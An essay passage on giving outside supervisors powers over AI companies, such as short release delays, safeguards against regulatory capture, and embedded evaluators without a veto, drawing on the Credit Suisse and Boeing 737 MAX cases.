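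Credit Suisse is a warning that outside checks can fail. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, never used its strongest power there. It reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. The bank still lost its customers' confidence, and UBS took it over in March 2023 in a rescue arranged in a few days. FINMA later asked for new powers, including the power to impose fines.

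A supervisor would understandably hesitate to shut a bank that size, since closing it could start the panic the supervisor wants to prevent. Delaying a new model's release for ten working days is a much smaller step. A supervisor of AI companies should therefore have modest powers that it can use often, as well as a drastic one for emergencies. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose recording and reviewing the supervisor's decisions not to act, which would make it harder to let 113 serious warnings pile up.

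Capture, in which supervisors come to share the outlook of the company they supervise, would be a constant danger. Few people can interpret the evidence from a powerful model, and many of them have worked for an AI company or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor's team and the company. They accept that these rules would reduce supervisors' dependence on the industry but not end it. They also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people after the regulator had let Boeing check much of the aircraft itself.

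If a supervisor stops a release because of something secret in the model's design, it may be unable to tell the public why, and outsiders then can't judge whether it was right. Companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that negotiators had discussed having employees watch embedded teams, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule seems reasonable for individuals, but the supervisor as a whole needs access to several companies, or it will have trouble telling an ordinary fault from an alarming one.

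Better access doesn't always produce a clear answer, either. METR had months of confidential data from Anthropic, and researchers at both organizations remained very unsure how to interpret much of it. A supervisor, like a company, therefore needs a rule, written beforehand, for what to do when the evidence is ambiguous.

### Why companies offer access without a veto

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators make the company's accountability easier to verify but do not reduce it, and that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". This position has some merit. If METR could stop a release, Anthropic's managers might treat a lack of objection from METR as approval and check less carefully themselves. METR would also share the blame for a disaster, even though it had not built the model or controlled most of the evidence.

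But an AI company's decision owner could still be responsible for a release that an outsider had the power to hold, just as a bank's directors are responsible for its losses even though a supervisor can restrict its business. The contract would only need to state that the absence of a hold is not an endorsement.

Competition is a better reason for caution, because a company that accepts an outside veto alone can fall weeks behind rivals that have not. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that binding stops take effect only once an agreed number of companies have signed. They also admit that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a company facing a very expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. They see the contract as a way to learn what works while legislators write a law.

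A company could meanwhile try a smaller version with the evaluators it already has. If they report a serious concern before launch, the company would delay the release for ten working days, and the board's safety committee would have to answer the evaluators in writing before the launch could go ahead. The evaluators would need new evidence to renew the delay, and the company would keep the final decision.
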